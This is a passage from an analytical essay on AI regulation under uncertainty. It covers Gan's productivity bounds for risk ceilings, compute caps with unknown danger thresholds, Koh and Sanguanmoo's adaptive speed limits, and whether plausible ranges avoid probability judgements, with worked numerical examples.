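A regulator that could rule out productivity below the central value could choose a policy with only 7.5 months of initial safety research, which gives up 4.1% of five-year services. A regulator using the plug-in rule would choose the same policy, which leaves no margin for error. If productivity were really 0.69, the hazard at the end would be more than four times the ceiling. A regulator that accounts for the uncertainty gives up the extra 9% of services to avoid that outcome.

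These figures are inputs and outputs of a scenario, not estimates. The 75%, the 18 months and the year of delay are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the central productivity to another of its judgements, that strict oversight would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25%. A full-speed risk below 75% would leave the productivity bounds unchanged, because it scales down the hazard and the matching ceiling together.

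The results depend more on whether early safety research still protects later models. If half of its value disappears as capability rises, the policy needs productivity of about 2.2 times the minimum for any policy, up from 1.21 times. The model also assumes that the developer obeys and that outsiders can measure the hazard. It represents the rival only as a deadline. In the companion paper, where the rival keeps racing, a ceiling on the leader's risk can raise the world's overall risk.

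A ceiling with no productivity bound would put no limit on the delay. In the scenario, a rule that slows development whenever the hazard reaches the ceiling causes 25 months of delay at half the central productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix each activity's share of compute instead keep the schedule fixed but let the risk vary. One such rule, which reserves 25% of compute for safety and cuts capability research to 7.7%, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because the developer would spend longer with dangerous models.

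### Limits that stop at an unknown threshold

Gan's model comes partly from environmental economics, where Tsur and Zemel (1996), among others, studied catastrophes whose probability depends on a stock that the planner controls. The planner learns from every harmless step, as with the reserve that has a hidden tipping point.

For the cap, this changes the fixed-harm calculation, in which each further order of magnitude of compute gains *v* and crossing T costs *H*. Suppose a crossing is obvious at once. If no run so far has caused harm, T must lie above the largest of them, *c*, and the best cap is no longer where v = H f(c) but where

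v = H × f(c) / (1 − F(c))

The fraction is the density of T at the cap divided by the probability that T is above the cap. With H = 10v, the regulator stops at 25.68, almost the same as the 25.69 cap for a single decision with the same losses.

The right cap now also depends on past runs. Suppose developers have already trained models with 10^26 FLOP, and those runs proved harmless. The regulator should not allow anything larger, because the fraction at 10^26 FLOP is 0.22 and one more step would bring more than twice as much expected harm as gain. But it has no reason to return to a cap of 10^25.68 FLOP, since runs between the two levels are already known to be safe. Two regulators with the same beliefs and values could therefore both be right to set different caps, if developers had already trained larger models under one of them.

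Keeping the cap fixed is safe only under the assumptions of the example. If the harm from crossing T took two years to appear, a year without visible harm at 10^26 FLOP would be little evidence that T had not been crossed. Most such models also assume that only the planner's actions change the stock. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* adds random movements. This is closer to a compute regulator's situation, because better training methods raise effective compute even while the cap stays fixed. All these models also assume that the planner knows the probability distribution of the threshold, so they can guide the use of a distribution over time but can't supply a better one if it is doubtful.

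### Adaptive speed limits

A regulator also knows less than the developer it regulates. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that scales up a technology that may turn out good or bad for society. Scaling up reveals information but cannot be reversed. Waiting may also reveal information, but it delays the benefits. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to scale, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain.

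The regulator can tax the firm, forbid some levels of technology, or do both. It does not know what the firm will learn or exactly how eager the firm is to scale up, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. At each date, the firm may scale up freely to a limit that depends on what the regulator has learned by then. To find this limit, the regulator works out what it would do if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

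Part of the proof is simple. If the firm has no private information, the regulator can't do better than run the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. If the firm knows more, it either goes up to the limit or stops short. It stops short only if it thinks waiting for news is worth the delay, and if waiting is worth it to a firm that is too eager, it is also worth it to society. The result is therefore never worse than what the regulator could have achieved alone.

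Other rules can offer the same guarantee, but when the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never want to replace halfway through. This matters for enforcement because a firm that expects the regulator to relent has a reason to test the limit. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), has a similar result for hard quotas that change as the regulator learns.

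A crude version for the running example would reapply the 5% quantile after each round of runs, assuming that tests are accurate and find nothing:

| Round | Cap | Largest run (FLOP) | Chance that danger begins below this cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.85 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 5% |
| 2 | 26.09 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10% |
| 3 | 26.25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 14% |
| 4 | 26.37 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 19% |

The last column gives the chance as of the outset. The steps shrink from a factor of 1.7 to 1.3 as the cap nears the middle of the distribution, so the rule slows developers down even though no one sets a speed. But the risks accumulate, and a regulator that accepts a 5% risk four times has accepted a 19% risk in all. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit accounts for this because the regulator plans all the steps together.

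Their guarantee holds however the firm learns and for a wide range of preferences, but it does not cover doubt about the danger. The regulator and the firm start from the same probability that the technology is bad, and the regulator needs that probability to calculate the speed limit. If the probability is far too low, the regulator will set the limit far too high.

### Whether a plausible set avoids probabilities

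Rules such as Gan's require the regulator to specify a set of possibilities instead of a distribution. A defender of distributions can reply that choosing the set is a judgement about probability. Nobody can show that T = 20 is impossible, so a regulator that leaves it out has decided that it is too unlikely to matter, without saying how unlikely.

Suppose the regulator says only that T lies between 25 and 29, and overshooting is nineteen times as bad as stopping short. Under the worst-case rule, the regulator chooses the cap c that minimizes the worst-case loss. This is where 19(c − 25) equals 29 − c, which gives a cap of 25.2. Although the regulator stated no distribution, it sets the same cap as if it had assumed that T was uniformly distributed between 25 and 29, because 25.2 is the 5% quantile of that distribution.

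Interested parties can influence the choice of a set as well as the choice of a distribution. Moving the bottom of the range from 25 to 24 lowers the cap by 0.95, and moving the top from 29 to 39 raises it by 0.5. A developer could therefore get a threefold higher limit just by insisting that danger might be extremely remote.

The counter-reply is that specifying a set requires much less than specifying a full distribution. Experts who would never agree on how probable each value of T is may agree that it isn't below 25, and careful tests of existing models can support that claim directly. In Gan's model, a regulator needs only evidence that productivity is above 0.69 of the central value, and doesn't have to say whether 0.8 is more likely than 1.2. Using a set also addresses the original complaint about false precision, because the regulator doesn't have to make claims about matters on which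 nobody has evidence.

This is a fair defence against anyone who demands a complete distribution, but the quantile rule needs only the level that T has a 5% chance of falling below. The worst-case rule needs the lowest plausible level and, less urgently, the highest. Both rules require experts to judge the lower tail, where they have the least evidence. The worst-case rule is less precise, however, because "plausible" is as vague as "very unlikely" in Anthropic's risk report. In the running example, drawing the line at a 0.1% chance instead of 5% lowers the bound tenfold. A regulator that asks for a lower bound can remove this ambiguity by also asking how likely T is to fall below it. It can then compare the experts' answers, and check them against results if the same experts make similar forecasts about harmless capabilities.
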